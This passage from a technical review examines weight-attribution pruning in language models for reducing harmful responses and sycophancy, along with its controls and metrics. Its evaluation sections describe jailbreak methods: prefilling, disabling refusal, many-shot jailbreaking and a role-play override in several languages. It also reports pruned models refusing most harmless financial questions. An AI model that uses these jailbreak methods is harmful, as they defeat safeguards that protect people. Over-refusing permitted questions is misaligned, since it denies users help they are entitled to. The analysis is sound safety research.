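Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, reports a case in which gradients poorly predict the effects of removing components. Ye trained small transformers to either reverse or sort lists of integers, with ten models per task, each from a different random start. Each model had four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLPs). The training lists had three to seven numbers and the test lists eight to eleven. Ye ranked the components twice, first by the size of their gradient on the longer lists, and then by how much accuracy fell when a component's average output replaced its actual output.

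The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with a mean rank correlation of 0.73. For sorting the mean was 0.32, and the ten models ranged from −0.11 to 0.73. In the sorting model with the negative correlation, Ye removed two components that had small gradients but large measured effects, and accuracy fell from 65% to 33%. Removing two with large gradients but small measured effects instead raised it to 68.5%. These figures come from a single model, and the drop to 33% is unsurprising because Ye chose those components partly for their large measured effects.

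Ye concludes that removing components with large gradients has unpredictable effects, harmless in most models and catastrophic in others. In nine sorting models, the effect on lists of the trained lengths ranged from a gain of 9 percentage points to a loss of 39. However, only one model had a catastrophic loss, and the next largest loss was 6 points.

The study ranks components by the size of the gradient alone, without multiplying by the weights or keeping the sign, so it does not test the first-order score. In the toy model, the gradient at $w = 0$ is −0.5, which is larger in size than at any positive weight, yet zeroing the weight there changes nothing. Ye also replaced outputs with their averages instead of zeroing weights. Ye attributes the gap to gradients following the training loss rather than generalisation, but the gradients came from the same longer lists as the accuracy measurements.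 A simpler explanation is that a gradient describes the response to a small change, and removing a whole attention head is a large one. The results give good reason not to treat gradient size as a measure of importance, but less reason to distrust gradient times weight.

### Remedies

The table compares several ways of estimating the change in loss when all the weights in an example go to zero.

| Method | Saturation, $w = 6$ | Redundancy | Double counting |
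|---|---|---|---|
| First-order scores, added up | 0.015 | 0 | 2 |
| With second-order terms | 0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescoring after each cut | 0.015 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, weights shrunk together | 0.691 | 1 | 1 |
| Zeroing each weight alone, effects added up | 0.691 | 0 | 2 |
| True change | 0.691 | 1 | 1 |

Rescoring means zeroing a few weights, computing new gradients on the altered model and then choosing the next few. Pochinkov and Schoots did this with neurons, while Shapira and colleagues score every weight on the original model and zero all the selected ones at once. Rescoring prevents double counting, because the score of $v$ drops to zero once $u$ is removed. It can also expose milder forms of redundancy. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$, both equal to 3, produce the saturated loss $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$. Each scores 0.007 at first, but zeroing one raises the other's score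 to 0.142. Rescoring fails in the strict example of hidden redundancy, because the gradient for $v$ is still zero after $u$ is removed. Choosing 1,000 weights in ten rounds would take ten times as much compute for scoring as choosing them all at once, which seems manageable.

Integrated gradients deals with curvature by averaging the gradient along the whole path from the current value to zero. For one weight,

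$$\ell(0)-\ell(w) = -w\int_0^1 \ell'(tw)\,dt,$$

which is exact. At $w = 6$, averaging only six gradients, taken at 5.5, 4.5 and so on down to 0.5, already gives 0.680. In the two-weight examples, shrinking both weights together assigns 0.5 to each, and the sum is correct.

It is hard to choose the path along which the weights shrink to zero. For a single weight, the method is pointless because zeroing the weight and running the model once gives the answer directly. If all the weights shrink together, most of the path runs through models too damaged to write sentences, and their gradients are weak evidence about the intact model. Shrinking only the relevant weights would work, but the method is supposed to find those weights in the first place.

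Learned masks do not fix the path in advance. In Matryoshka attribution, every component has an adjustable score. Each training step draws a random number $k$ and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with a mask value of 1 computes its activation as usual, one with a value of 0 takes its activation from a counterfactual prompt, and intermediate values blend the two. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ varies, training produces one ranking that works for sets of every size. The ranking can also reflect interactions between components, because many of them change together.

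Arora and colleagues prove that Matryoshka attribution starts close to the simpler methods. The gradient at its first step amounts to activation difference times gradient, computed in the partly masked model with an average subtracted. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores, averaged over the random choices, equal a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from both. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a model still performs a task when only the top-ranked components keep their activations, Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 and the next best entry 1.95. That measure gives most of its weight to large sets of components. On a second measure, which rewards small sets that preserve the answer, integrated gradients did slightly better for some kinds of component.

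These rankings show which components to keep, but targeted pruning requires knowing which to remove. In the redundancy example, keeping either weight preserves the response, so a learned ranking may put only one of them near the top. Zeroing that weight alone would not change the response. A learned mask could serve as a probe, but only if it were trained on the damage that removal causes.

Direct masking avoids the first-order approximation. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) mask one attention head at a time and measure the increase in loss on 384 to 768 reasoning problems. This is practical for about a thousand heads but not for billions of weights, so they convert each head's result into a factor between 1 and 10, multiply the magnitudes of the head's weights by it, and prune the weights with the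 smallest products. MLP weights receive the average factor of the heads in their layer. The method, called Causal Attribution Pruning, does not test individual weights by masking them, and it ranks the weights within each head by magnitude alone.

Sheth and colleagues' method, which masks attention heads one at a time, gave mixed results. With 20% of the weights in Llama-3-8B set to zero, the model scored 70.8% on a set of science questions, compared with 43.9% for Wanda, but 65.4% on school mathematics, compared with 72.1%. At 50%, performance largely collapsed, with a perplexity of 428 against 56 for Wanda. They attribute this to their coarse treatment of the MLPs. They did not compare the method with gradient times weight, so we can't tell from this experiment whether exact measurements on whole heads work better than approximate ones on single weights. Masking heads one at a time would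 also miss pairs of heads that can replace each other.

### What the errors do to the probe

Kramár and colleagues use the gradient only to decide which components to test first, and then test those by patching them. This soon exposes components that scored too high, but it misses any that scored too low to be tested, and finding those would mean testing every component. To limit this risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it could also miss strongly redundant components.

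B-TAP measures the effect of setting all the selected weights to zero together. The measured effect is valid even if the scores predicted it badly, but it does not show that each of 1,000 pruned weights contributed. Some may have been selected only because of double counting or a poor estimate. The method can also miss important weights because they were saturated or had a substitute, so a behaviour that survives pruning may still depend on a small group of weights that the method missed. For both reasons, when pruning weakens a behaviour, the number of pruned weights does not show how many the behaviour uses.

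## How preservation sets protect other abilities

Ranking weights only by their effect on the target behaviour would select the wrong ones for a probe, even if the scores were exact. Many of the weights with the largest effect on a sycophantic answer also affect every other answer, and zeroing them would reduce sycophancy by ruining the model. B-TAP tries to prevent this by not pruning weights that rank high on the preservation set.

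### Why the top weights serve other abilities too

The loss measures how likely the response is, which depends mostly on abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. To give a sycophantic option letter, a model must read the question, match letters to options, and reply with a letter instead of a sentence. A harmful reply of several paragraphs also depends on grammar and on staying on topic. A weight that supports any of these abilities gets a positive pruning score, even though it also supports many other responses.

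In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user asks for five steps to commit fraud. To respond responsibly, a model must understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and word a suitable reply, all of which draw on general language ability. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work on "super weights", single weights whose removal can wreck a model's general functioning. A model that produces gibberish no longer flatters users, so a fall in the target behaviour means little unless other abilities survive.

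The settings that Orgad and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give a rough idea of how much the weights that support harmful responses overlap with the protected weights. They started with the 0.004% of weights that most strongly supported harmful responses, but report pruning only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model. If both figures are right, protection removed roughly 70% or more of the candidates. The protected weights were the top 0.07% on the preservation set, so protection would have removed fewer than one in a thousand candidates if they had been chosen at random. This estimate is inferred from rounded numbers. It can't be repeated for their two Qwen models because they started with 0.001% and 0.0007% of the weights, which is already within the range they report pruning.

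Some of this overlap arises because both scores are proportional to the size of the weight, so a large weight that receives large inputs tends to rank high on any text.

### A selection over six weights

Suppose a model has six weights with the following scores. The pruning score keeps its sign, while the preservation score averages absolute values.

| Weight | Pruning score | Preservation score |
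|---|---|---|
| a | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| b | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| d | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| e | 0 | 0 |
| f | −0.04 | 0.01 |

With a pruning budget of two weights and no protection, the researcher would zero a and b. To first order, this raises the loss on the target responses by 0.16 and changes the loss on the preservation responses by up to 0.21. If the researcher protects the two weights with the highest preservation scores, a and d, the same budget is spent on b and c. The predicted increase in target loss then falls by a quarter, to 0.12, and the upper bound on the predicted change in preservation loss falls by six sevenths, to 0.03.

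Protecting weight d makes no difference here, since it ranked too low to be pruned anyway. Weight f has a low preservation score but is a bad choice for pruning, because zeroing it would make the target behaviour more likely.

Protection depends on a threshold, so a weight just below it gets no penalty. Pochinkov and Schoots instead divided a score for the unwanted behaviour by a score for everything else, as did Si and colleagues. In this example, the ratio would also rank b (7) and c (2.5) above a (0.45). But a weight with almost no effect can rank highest. For example, a pruning score of 0.0001 and a preservation score of 0.000001 give a ratio of 100.

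### Two selection rules

Wei and colleagues proposed the rule that B-TAP adapts, which they call the set difference. They take the top $q$ percent of weights by the score for the target behaviour, and from this list they delete every weight that is also in the top $p$ percent by the score for general ability:

$$\text{pruned weights} = T_{\text{prune}}(q)\setminus T_{\text{pres}}(p).$$

They rank the weights within each row of a matrix, so a share of 1% would select 41 weights from each row of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Orgad and colleagues kept the set difference and added the signed pruning score.

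Under this rule, $q$ sets the number of candidates, and the researcher prunes only those that aren't protected. In the six-weight example, the top two candidates are a and b. The protected weights are a and d, so the researcher prunes only b. To prune two weights, the researcher would have to start from the top three. Orgad and colleagues used the same $p$ and $q$ to prune for different abilities, such as producing harmful text and explaining why a request is harmful, so that differences in the number of pruned weights would not distort the comparison. Using the same settings keeps those numbers similar only if protection removes a similar share of the candidates each time.

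Shapira and colleagues first protect the top $p$ percent of weights in each matrix by preservation score. They then prune the $n$ remaining weights that rank highest on the pruning set, so the number of pruned weights is fixed. In the example, with $n = 2$, they prune b and c.

If both rules use the same ranking, raising $q$ until $n$ unprotected candidates remain makes them select the same weights. A fixed budget makes different cuts easier to compare, but it can also bring in useless weights. With a budget of four, the rule would have to take b, c, e and f, even though zeroing e does nothing and zeroing f strengthens the behaviour. This is very unlikely when the budget is 1,000 out of billions of weights.

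The table shows the settings for harmful responses and for sycophancy. Alpaca supplies the general instructions, and the other two datasets contain multiple-choice questions.

| | Orgad and colleagues | Shapira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning set | 412 harmful responses | 512 sycophantic answers |
| Preservation set | 412 Alpaca examples | 256 Alpaca examples, 128 questions from CommonsenseQA, 128 from ARC-Challenge |
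| Protected share, $p$ | 0.07%, 0.01% or 0.007%, depending on the model | 0.005% of each matrix |
| Weights pruned | the unprotected part of the top 0.004%, 0.001% or 0.0007% | 1,000 |

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.005% is about 839 of the 16.8 million weights. Across the Llama model's roughly seven billion eligible weights, that is about 350,000 protected weights, compared with 1,000 pruned ones.

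### Why the selection can't locate a behaviour

Raw pruning scores can differ in scale from one matrix to another, so Shapira and colleagues convert each score into a percentile rank among the unprotected weights of its own matrix. They then pool the ranks from all matrices and take the highest 1,000.

Suppose the candidate weights in one matrix have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and those in another have scores of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Selecting two weights by raw score would take those with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, both from the first matrix. Selecting two by percentile rank within each matrix would take the highest-scoring weight from each, with scores of 0.9 and 0.05.

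The same thing happens on a large scale. In a matrix with $N$ candidates, the weight in $k$th place has a percentile rank of about $1-k/N$, so taking the highest ranks from the pool selects nearly the same fraction of candidates from every matrix. For the Llama model, the budget is one weight in seven million, or two or three weights from each query or output matrix, seven to nine from each of the larger MLP matrices, and at most one from each key or value matrix.

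Under Shapira and colleagues' rule, a chart of the pruned weights by layer would look almost flat whether sycophancy depended on three layers or on all 32, though they do not report this consequence. To locate a behaviour's weights, a researcher would need another method, such as zeroing only the selected weights in one range of layers at a time, as Orgad and colleagues did for harmful responses. Ranking within rows, as Wei and colleagues do, creates a similar problem. Every row starts with the same share of candidates, so any difference between layers in the final selection reflects how many candidates protection removed.

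Spreading the cuts so evenly probably also wastes some of them. If only a few matrices matter for sycophancy, most of the 1,000 cuts fall elsewhere, and the tenth-best weight to remove from an important matrix may survive. The measured effect would then be smaller than the effect of removing the best choice of 1,000 weights.

### Choosing what to protect, and how much

Protection ignores the sign of the score because a change in either direction is unwelcome. Orgad and colleagues add that the sign is more sensitive to noise and harder to interpret. They also found that combining a signed pruning score with an unsigned preservation score gave the best trade-off. Ignoring the sign also makes sense when the preservation set uses Alpaca's reference answers. The model didn't write those answers, so a cut that makes them more likely may have changed only the model's style.

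Raising $q$ adds candidates and weakens the target behaviour, but usually harms other abilities too. Raising $p$ protects more of those abilities, but eventually it also protects everything that the behaviour depends on. Orgad and colleagues tuned the sizes $p$ and $q$ together on 100 harmful requests that they had not used for scoring. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores responses from 0 to 1, and used accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, as a proxy for general ability. Among the settings that brought harmfulness below 0.1, they chose the one with the highest TriviaQA accuracy. If there were none, they chose the setting with the lowest harmfulness that lost no more than a tenth of the accuracy, for example from 50% to 45%.

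TriviaQA accuracy is therefore a weak test of the pruned models, because Orgad and colleagues used it to help choose the models' settings. They also say they aimed to show that harmful and benign abilities can be separated, not to find the best settings, so differences between models in how much harmfulness fell should not carry much weight.

In preliminary tests, 412 preservation examples worked better than 128, but larger samples brought no meaningful improvement. Orgad and colleagues found that using fewer than 50 pruning examples often damaged general ability, presumably because the average score then depends too much on the wording of particular responses.

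To measure how much the choice of examples affects which weights are selected, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with three random seeds, drawing new examples for both the pruning set and the preservation set each time. On average, two selections shared 84.7% of their 1,000 weights in the Llama model and 69.9% in the Qwen model. Most of the selection is therefore stable, but about 150 weights in Llama and 300 in Qwen depend on which examples are drawn. Because both sets changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the differences.

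The type of example probably matters more than the particular sample. Half of the preservation set in the sycophancy experiment consists of plain questions from the same two datasets as the pruning set, answered correctly and without any remark from the user. Weights that help the model read such questions and reply with a letter should score high on both sets, so protection will tend to remove them from the pruning candidates. The remaining candidates should have more to do with the user's remark. The preservation set in the experiment on harmful responses had no such counterparts. It consisted of general instructions, with safety-related prompts filtered out. The filter makes sense because examples too close to the target behaviour could protect the weights that the researchers were looking for, but it may also leave weights that help the model read safety-related prompts unprotected.

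### Abilities outside the preservation set

A preservation set protects an ability only if its examples draw on the weights that the ability needs. Orgad and colleagues thought that pruning for harmful responses might also harm legitimate financial advice, because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as questions about strategies for insider trading. To test this, they generated a set of harmless financial questions and put them to each model before and after pruning.

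Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The share it answered at length fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The pruned Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but often apologised before answering. The 14-billion-parameter version did so on 73.0% of the questions and the 32-billion-parameter version on 45.9%, although neither had apologised before pruning. General abilities had appeared largely intact on standard benchmarks.

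Orgad and colleagues say their account predicts this kind of spillover because the mechanism they disrupted is closely tied to the topics that a model has learned to refuse. That may be right, but pruning would produce the same result if the weights for harmless financial advice were separate but unprotected. Adding harmless financial questions to the preservation set could help distinguish these explanations. If pruning still reduced harmful responses and the model answered the harmless questions again, the two abilities would be at least partly separable. If protecting the harmless answers made pruning ineffective against harmful responses, the two abilities would probably depend on the same key weights.

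Pruning can weaken even abilities that the preservation set covers. The largest drop on general benchmarks was in following instructions, although the set consisted entirely of instructions and responses. Orgad and colleagues found that the pruned models had become more cautious and refused too often. They conclude that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal. An ordinary Alpaca instruction gives the model little reason to refuse, so weights that prevent unnecessary refusals may hardly affect the loss on that instruction.

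The choice of pruning set may also affect which abilities survive. Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow field makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. When they pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using examples of bad advice on extreme sports, its performance on programming tasks dropped significantly. They suggest that their settings may explain such losses. This is plausible here, because for extreme sports they treated 0.002% of weights as candidates for pruning and protected only 0.005%. For bad medical advice they used the same share of candidates but protected twice as many weights, and for risky financial advice they protected the same share but used half as many candidates. The examples themselves may also have contributed, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the settings.

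### How exclusion builds in selectivity

Protection makes pruning useful as a probe, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. The researcher exempts the weights that matter most for general responses and prunes some of the others, so the selection partly guarantees the finding that general abilities survive.

A behaviour might depend on 100 weights, 90 of which also support general abilities. If the preservation set protects those 90 and the researcher prunes the other 10, the behaviour may weaken noticeably with little effect on anything else. This would show that part of what the behaviour depends on is separable, but not that the behaviour has its own separate set of weights, since 90 of the 100 are shared.

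Excluding protected weights doesn't guarantee that pruning the rest will reduce the target behaviour. If a behaviour used only shared weights, protecting them would leave nothing effective to prune. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to remove Llama's ability to detect harmful requests. As they pruned more aggressively, detection, TriviaQA accuracy and the coherence of the model's responses declined together, and they could not find a way to remove detection selectively.

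They found a similar result with factual recall. When they used TriviaQA answers as the pruning set, the ability to produce harmful text fell roughly in line with factual accuracy. They take this as evidence that B-TAP cannot isolate every ability. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because many general instructions require factual knowledge. A preservation set of such instructions probably protects some of the weights that support factual recall, which would make recall harder to remove selectively however the model organises it.

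Exclusion also affects comparisons between two selections. Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights using trivia questions with no added claims and found that only about 1% of them were also in the sycophancy selection. But their preservation set contains factual questions, so weights that matter a great deal for both factual answers and sycophancy are likely to be missing from both selections. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that sycophancy and factual recall depend on different weights. It does show that the two selections have little in common once protection has removed the weights most important to general responses. (Even 1% means ten shared weights, and chance alone would almost never produce one.)

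The most informative tests use abilities that are in neither the set used to find weights to prune nor the preservation set. For the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues, mathematics and programming benchmarks are better evidence than TriviaQA because they were not used in the tuning, although a general collection of instructions may include a few similar tasks. Shapira and colleagues left claims from experts, textbooks and other reliable sources out of both sets, so they neither searched for weights that help a model use such claims nor protected those weights. Their pruned models also became less responsive to reliable sources, and this result was not built into the selection of weights.

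If an ability survives pruning without being represented in the preservation set, that is good evidence that the pruning was selective. A decline in an unprotected ability supports a narrower conclusion. The pruned model responds less to reliable sources, which shows that the 1,000 pruned weights together support more than sycophancy. But a different 1,000, chosen with reliable-source examples in the preservation set, might reduce sycophancy without weakening that response.

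## Controls that show the chosen weights matter

If harmful or sycophantic answers become rarer after targeted pruning, the pruned weights may have supported them, but there are other possible explanations. Zeroing the same number of other weights of similar size might have had the same effect. The weights might matter only for the examples used to select them, the model might have got worse at everything, or the test might be scoring its answers wrongly. Researchers use different controls to check each of these explanations.

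### Matched random pruning

The simplest control zeroes the same number of weights, chosen at random. A plain random draw would be a poor comparison because it would take mostly small weights, while the first-order score is proportional to the weight and so favours large ones. It would also distribute the pruned weights differently across the matrices. Matched random pruning, as constructed by Orgad and colleagues, removes both differences.

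1. Run the targeted procedure and record which weights it selects in every matrix.
2. Within each matrix, sort the selected weights by absolute value into 20 bins holding roughly equal numbers.
3. For each bin, draw the same number of unselected weights of that size at random from the same matrix. If there aren't enough, draw from the neighbouring bins.
4. Zero the drawn weights instead of the selected ones, and repeat the tests.

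If targeted pruning removes five weights with absolute values between 0.30 and 0.32 from one matrix, the control removes five other weights of about that size from the same matrix.

Orgad and colleagues drew three such sets for each of their three models. They measured harmfulness without a jailbreak, with prefilling (the attacker writes the opening of a compliant reply and the model continues it), with refusal disabled by pruning, and with both attacks together. Random pruning left harmfulness at the unpruned model's level in all four conditions and did not change benchmark scores.

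The result was the same for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model gives up its initial answer after the user's remark. Across 12 test conditions in each of two models, random pruning never changed this rate by more than half a percentage point. On new questions with the same wording as the pruning set, targeted pruning lowered it from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen.

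Their matching is coarser, because they sort all the weights in a matrix by absolute value, split them into ten equal groups, and match within those groups. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the top group contains everything above 1.64 in absolute value and averages about 2.06. If most of the targeted weights are around 4, the random weights matched to them would be only about half as large. Orgad and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they base their bins on the sizes of the selected weights.

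This control is more convincing when random pruning has almost no effect, rather than just a smaller effect than targeted pruning. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which temporarily zeroes neurons to judge whether a model can stop reasoning, discards any case in which random pruning also changes the outcome substantially, even if targeted pruning has a much larger effect. In such cases, the model may simply be sensitive to disturbance at that point. Both B-TAP experiments would pass this stricter test.

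However, almost any sensible way of choosing weights would have a larger effect than a control that does nothing. Orgad and colleagues expected zeroing random weights to have no effect, because very few individual weights in a large model matter on their own. The random weights match the selected ones in size and matrix, but not in the inputs they multiply or the outputs they feed. Zeroing weights with unusually large inputs might reduce harmful responses even if those weights aren't specific to harm.

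### Pruning the next-ranked weights

A stricter control prunes other high-scoring weights. Orgad and colleagues left the top-ranked weights for harmful responses untouched and pruned the next group in the ranking, using the same settings and removing a similar number of weights. This reduced harmfulness too, but always by less than pruning the top group.

The two cuts had similar effects when the attack used prefilling alone. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the models that had lost the next-ranked weights kept considerably more of their ability to produce harmful text than those that had lost the chosen weights. One possible reason is that removing the next-ranked weights works partly by making the model refuse again after a prefilled opening, which the model can't do once refusal is disabled.

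In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmful responses only modestly less than pruning the top group did, but it damaged instruction following more. In the two Qwen models, it damaged general abilities less than pruning the top group did, but it also reduced harmfulness much less. The top group therefore gives a better trade-off in both families.

These results support the ranking, but they don't show a sharp boundary between weights that contribute to harmful responses and weights that don't. The effect seems to decline gradually down the ranking, so the size of the pruned set reflects the researcher's settings. Shapira and colleagues compared their pruning with random pruning, system prompts and activation steering (adding a fixed direction to the activations), but not with pruning the next-ranked weights, so their evidence for the ranking is weaker.

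The sign of the score provides another check. As described earlier, zeroing weights that suppress harmful responses makes models more harmful. If the effect depended only on how influential the weights were, zeroing weights with scores of opposite sign should not have opposite effects.

### New questions, wordings and datasets

Among billions of weights, some will score high because of chance patterns in the few hundred examples used to score them. Zeroing those weights might lower sycophancy only on those examples. Testing the pruned model on new material guards against this.

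Orgad and colleagues selected the weights for harmful responses using requests from AdvBench, and ran most of the tests on a different collection, HEx-PHI. They also varied the attacks. For example, they translated the requests into nine languages and added an English role-play instruction designed to override the model's safeguards. The harmfulness score, averaged over these languages and English, fell by more than 99% in all three models.

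Shapira and colleagues changed the wording in stages. The pruning set contained plain statements such as "I believe the answer is" followed by an option. Their test prompts included close paraphrases, more natural remarks about checking homework, and different kinds of pressure, such as a user saying that C would help their argument. They also used questions from OpenBookQA, a dataset they had kept out of the selection.

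In Llama, pruning lowered the flip rate by 35% of its original value on new questions with the old wording, and by 32%, from 56.5% to 38.6%, on OpenBookQA with the more natural remarks, so the effect hardly depends on the original wording. However, OpenBookQA is a fairly mild test of a new dataset because it consists of multiple-choice science questions, like ARC-Challenge, one of the two datasets used for selection. The new kinds of pressure are a bigger change than the new dataset.

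Changing the prompt can undo a result, as it did for a probing classifier that Shapira and colleagues trained to detect sycophantic answers. The classifier was 99.4% accurate with the wording used for selection, but 50.8% accurate when the user pushed back after the model had answered. It still ranked sycophantic answers above others fairly well, but its original threshold no longer separated them. Pruning remained effective under the same pushback, reducing Llama's flip rate from 84.7% to 48.6%.

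### Checking for broad damage

To check whether pruning had damaged the models more broadly, Orgad and colleagues ran 17 benchmarks covering reasoning, factual knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Shapira and colleagues ran 12 tasks.

The random control shows how much these scores vary after a cut that has little effect. On a set of programming problems, Llama scored 64.0% before pruning, 64.6% after targeted pruning and 61.6% after random pruning, so a difference of two or three points on this set means little. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Qwen scored 67.9% before pruning, 67.5% after random pruning and 64.3% after targeted pruning. The drop after targeted pruning looks more like a small but real loss.

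General measures such as perplexity can miss severe damage to one ability, as Faumi (2026) shows in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. Faumi pruned GPT-2 and tested it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that appears once. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons by magnitude left in place all 26 attention heads known to handle this task, but the heads that normally promote the correct name now worked against it. Accuracy was 17.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Yet this model's perplexity was 74.6, compared with 140.1 for a model with randomly pruned heads, which would suggest that it was the less damaged of the two. B-TAP removes a much smaller share of a model, so this result shows a limitation of perplexity but isn't evidence of similar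 damage in B-TAP models.

Sycophancy needs a more specific check, because a pruned model that relies less on the user's claims may have become worse at using anything in the prompt. To test this, Shapira and colleagues replaced the labels in two classification tasks with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". In the sentiment task, the prompt contained eight labelled film reviews, four for each label, and the model had to infer what the words meant and label a ninth. In the other task, the prompt contained twelve news articles on four topics. The labels' meanings changed between queries, so the model could not rely on what it had learned in training.

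| Arbitrary-label task | Chance | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50% | 90% | 88% | 62% | 68% |
| News topic | 25% | 42% | 43% | 35% | 39% |

Llama's sentiment score is good evidence that it can still learn from examples in the prompt. The other scores are weaker evidence, particularly for Qwen, which was not far above chance to begin with. Each score is based on 100 queries and has a standard error of about three to five percentage points, so moderate damage could easily go unnoticed.

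Coherence scores help distinguish a refusal or a harmless answer from gibberish. Orgad and colleagues had another language model rate the coherence of responses from 0 to 1. After pruning for harmful responses, coherence on prefilled harmful requests barely changed in Llama (0.72 to 0.69) but fell from 0.96 to 0.75 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On trivia questions it stayed at about 0.94 in both models. Testing only on trivia would therefore have missed Qwen's loss of coherence on harmful requests.

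### When the score is misleading

How responses are scored can also distort the result. Some studies of jailbreaks count an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot". This works reasonably well for an intact model, which usually either refuses or complies, but a pruned model sometimes does neither. Some of the responses Orgad and colleagues collected were one letter repeated over and over, which a test for refusal phrases would count as compliance. This error makes a pruned model appear more harmful than it is and so hides the effect of pruning.

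The many-shot jailbreaking tests filled the prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. A damaged model may repeat parts of those exchanges without answering the new request. A classifier that checks whether a response contains harmful content can't distinguish this repetition from an answer, so the tests used StrongREJECT, which also considers how specific the response is to the request.

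StrongREJECT can overestimate harmfulness too. After fine-tuning Llama on 30 harmful examples, Orgad and colleagues asked it for a tool that generates fake reviews. The unpruned model described the tool's features in detail and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description but still scored 0.81. They therefore also scored the fine-tuned models with a judge that ignores the prefilled opening and rates how useful the rest of the response would be to a malicious user.

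Sycophancy is easier to score because the answer is an option letter, but pruning can lower the flip rate even if the user's claim has as much influence as before. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 20%, and the user's endorsement raises that option's log-odds by 2. The probability rises to 65%, and the model changes its answer. If pruning had lowered the starting probability to 5%, the same increase in log-odds would raise it only to 28%, and the model would keep its original answer.

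Shapira and colleagues therefore also report how far the log-odds moved towards a wrong option when the user endorsed it. Pruning reduced the average movement from 5.59 to 3.63 in Llama and from 16.37 to 9.42 in Qwen, which confirms that it reduced the influence of the user's claim.

### Curves over many pruning budgets

A single pruned model shows only how much the target behaviour and other abilities declined at one level of pruning. Suppose pruning one model cuts harmfulness by 60% and accuracy by two points, while pruning another cuts harmfulness by 80% and accuracy by eight points. Harmfulness might be less separable from other abilities in the second model, or the researcher might just have pruned it more heavily.

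To compare separability, Orgad and colleagues pruned each model at many settings and plotted harmfulness against TriviaQA accuracy. If a behaviour is separable, harmfulness falls steeply before accuracy drops much. Otherwise the two fall together, as they did when the pruning set consisted of factual answers.

They summarise each curve by the largest reduction in harmfulness within a given loss of accuracy. With prefilling and a maximum loss of 0.05 (five percentage points), the reduction was 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 65.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. With a maximum loss of 0.10, the reductions were 94.9% and 90.4% respectively. The two models would look almost equally separable if compared only at the looser limit.

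These summaries have some biases. Taking the best result from many settings favours settings that did well by chance. A loss of 0.05 is also a larger share of a weak model's accuracy than of a strong one's. A percentage reduction doesn't show the starting level. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's harmfulness score under prefilling fell by 96.3%, but it was only 0.17 before pruning. The curves also measure lost capability only by TriviaQA accuracy, although the largest losses on general benchmarks were in instruction following.

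Controls should also vary the strength of the attack, because the effect of pruning can depend on it. In their summary of many-shot jailbreaking, Orgad and colleagues report that pruning reduced Llama's harmfulness by 44% with 256 invented exchanges. In their full results, the pruned model had a slightly higher harmfulness score than the original with 16 exchanges, at 0.245 against 0.218.

### Measuring the overlap between selections

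Researchers also compare which weights the procedure selects for different behaviours. For two sets $A$ and $B$ of $n$ weights each, the overlap fraction and the Jaccard index are

$$f = \frac{|A\cap B|}{n}, \qquad J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two sets of 1,000 weights have 500 in common, the overlap fraction $f$ is 0.5 and the Jaccard index $J$ is 500/1,500, or about 0.33. For sets of equal size, $J = f/(2-f)$, so $J$ is lower than $f$ unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common.

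Chance overlap is tiny. Each weight in a random set of 1,000 has a probability of 1,000 in seven billion of belonging to another such set, so on average the two share

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00014$$

weights. Only about one pair of sets in 7,000 would share even a single weight. Like random pruning, this is an easy baseline to beat. A selection for an unrelated ability, such as factual recall, is a more demanding comparison.

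Seed stability, the overlap between selections for the *same* behaviour on freshly drawn examples, is the upper end of the scale. It was only about 70% to 85% for sycophancy, so an overlap of a third between sycophancy and another behaviour is more substantial than if repeated selections always matched.

Two sets of weights can have a small Jaccard index and still share many weights. Orgad and colleagues selected separate sets for producing harmful text, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it, and found Jaccard indices below 0.033 for every pair. They reasonably call the sets largely disjoint. But at an index of 0.033, two sets of 60,000 weights, roughly the number they pruned in Llama, would share about 3,800 weights, compared with less than one expected by chance.

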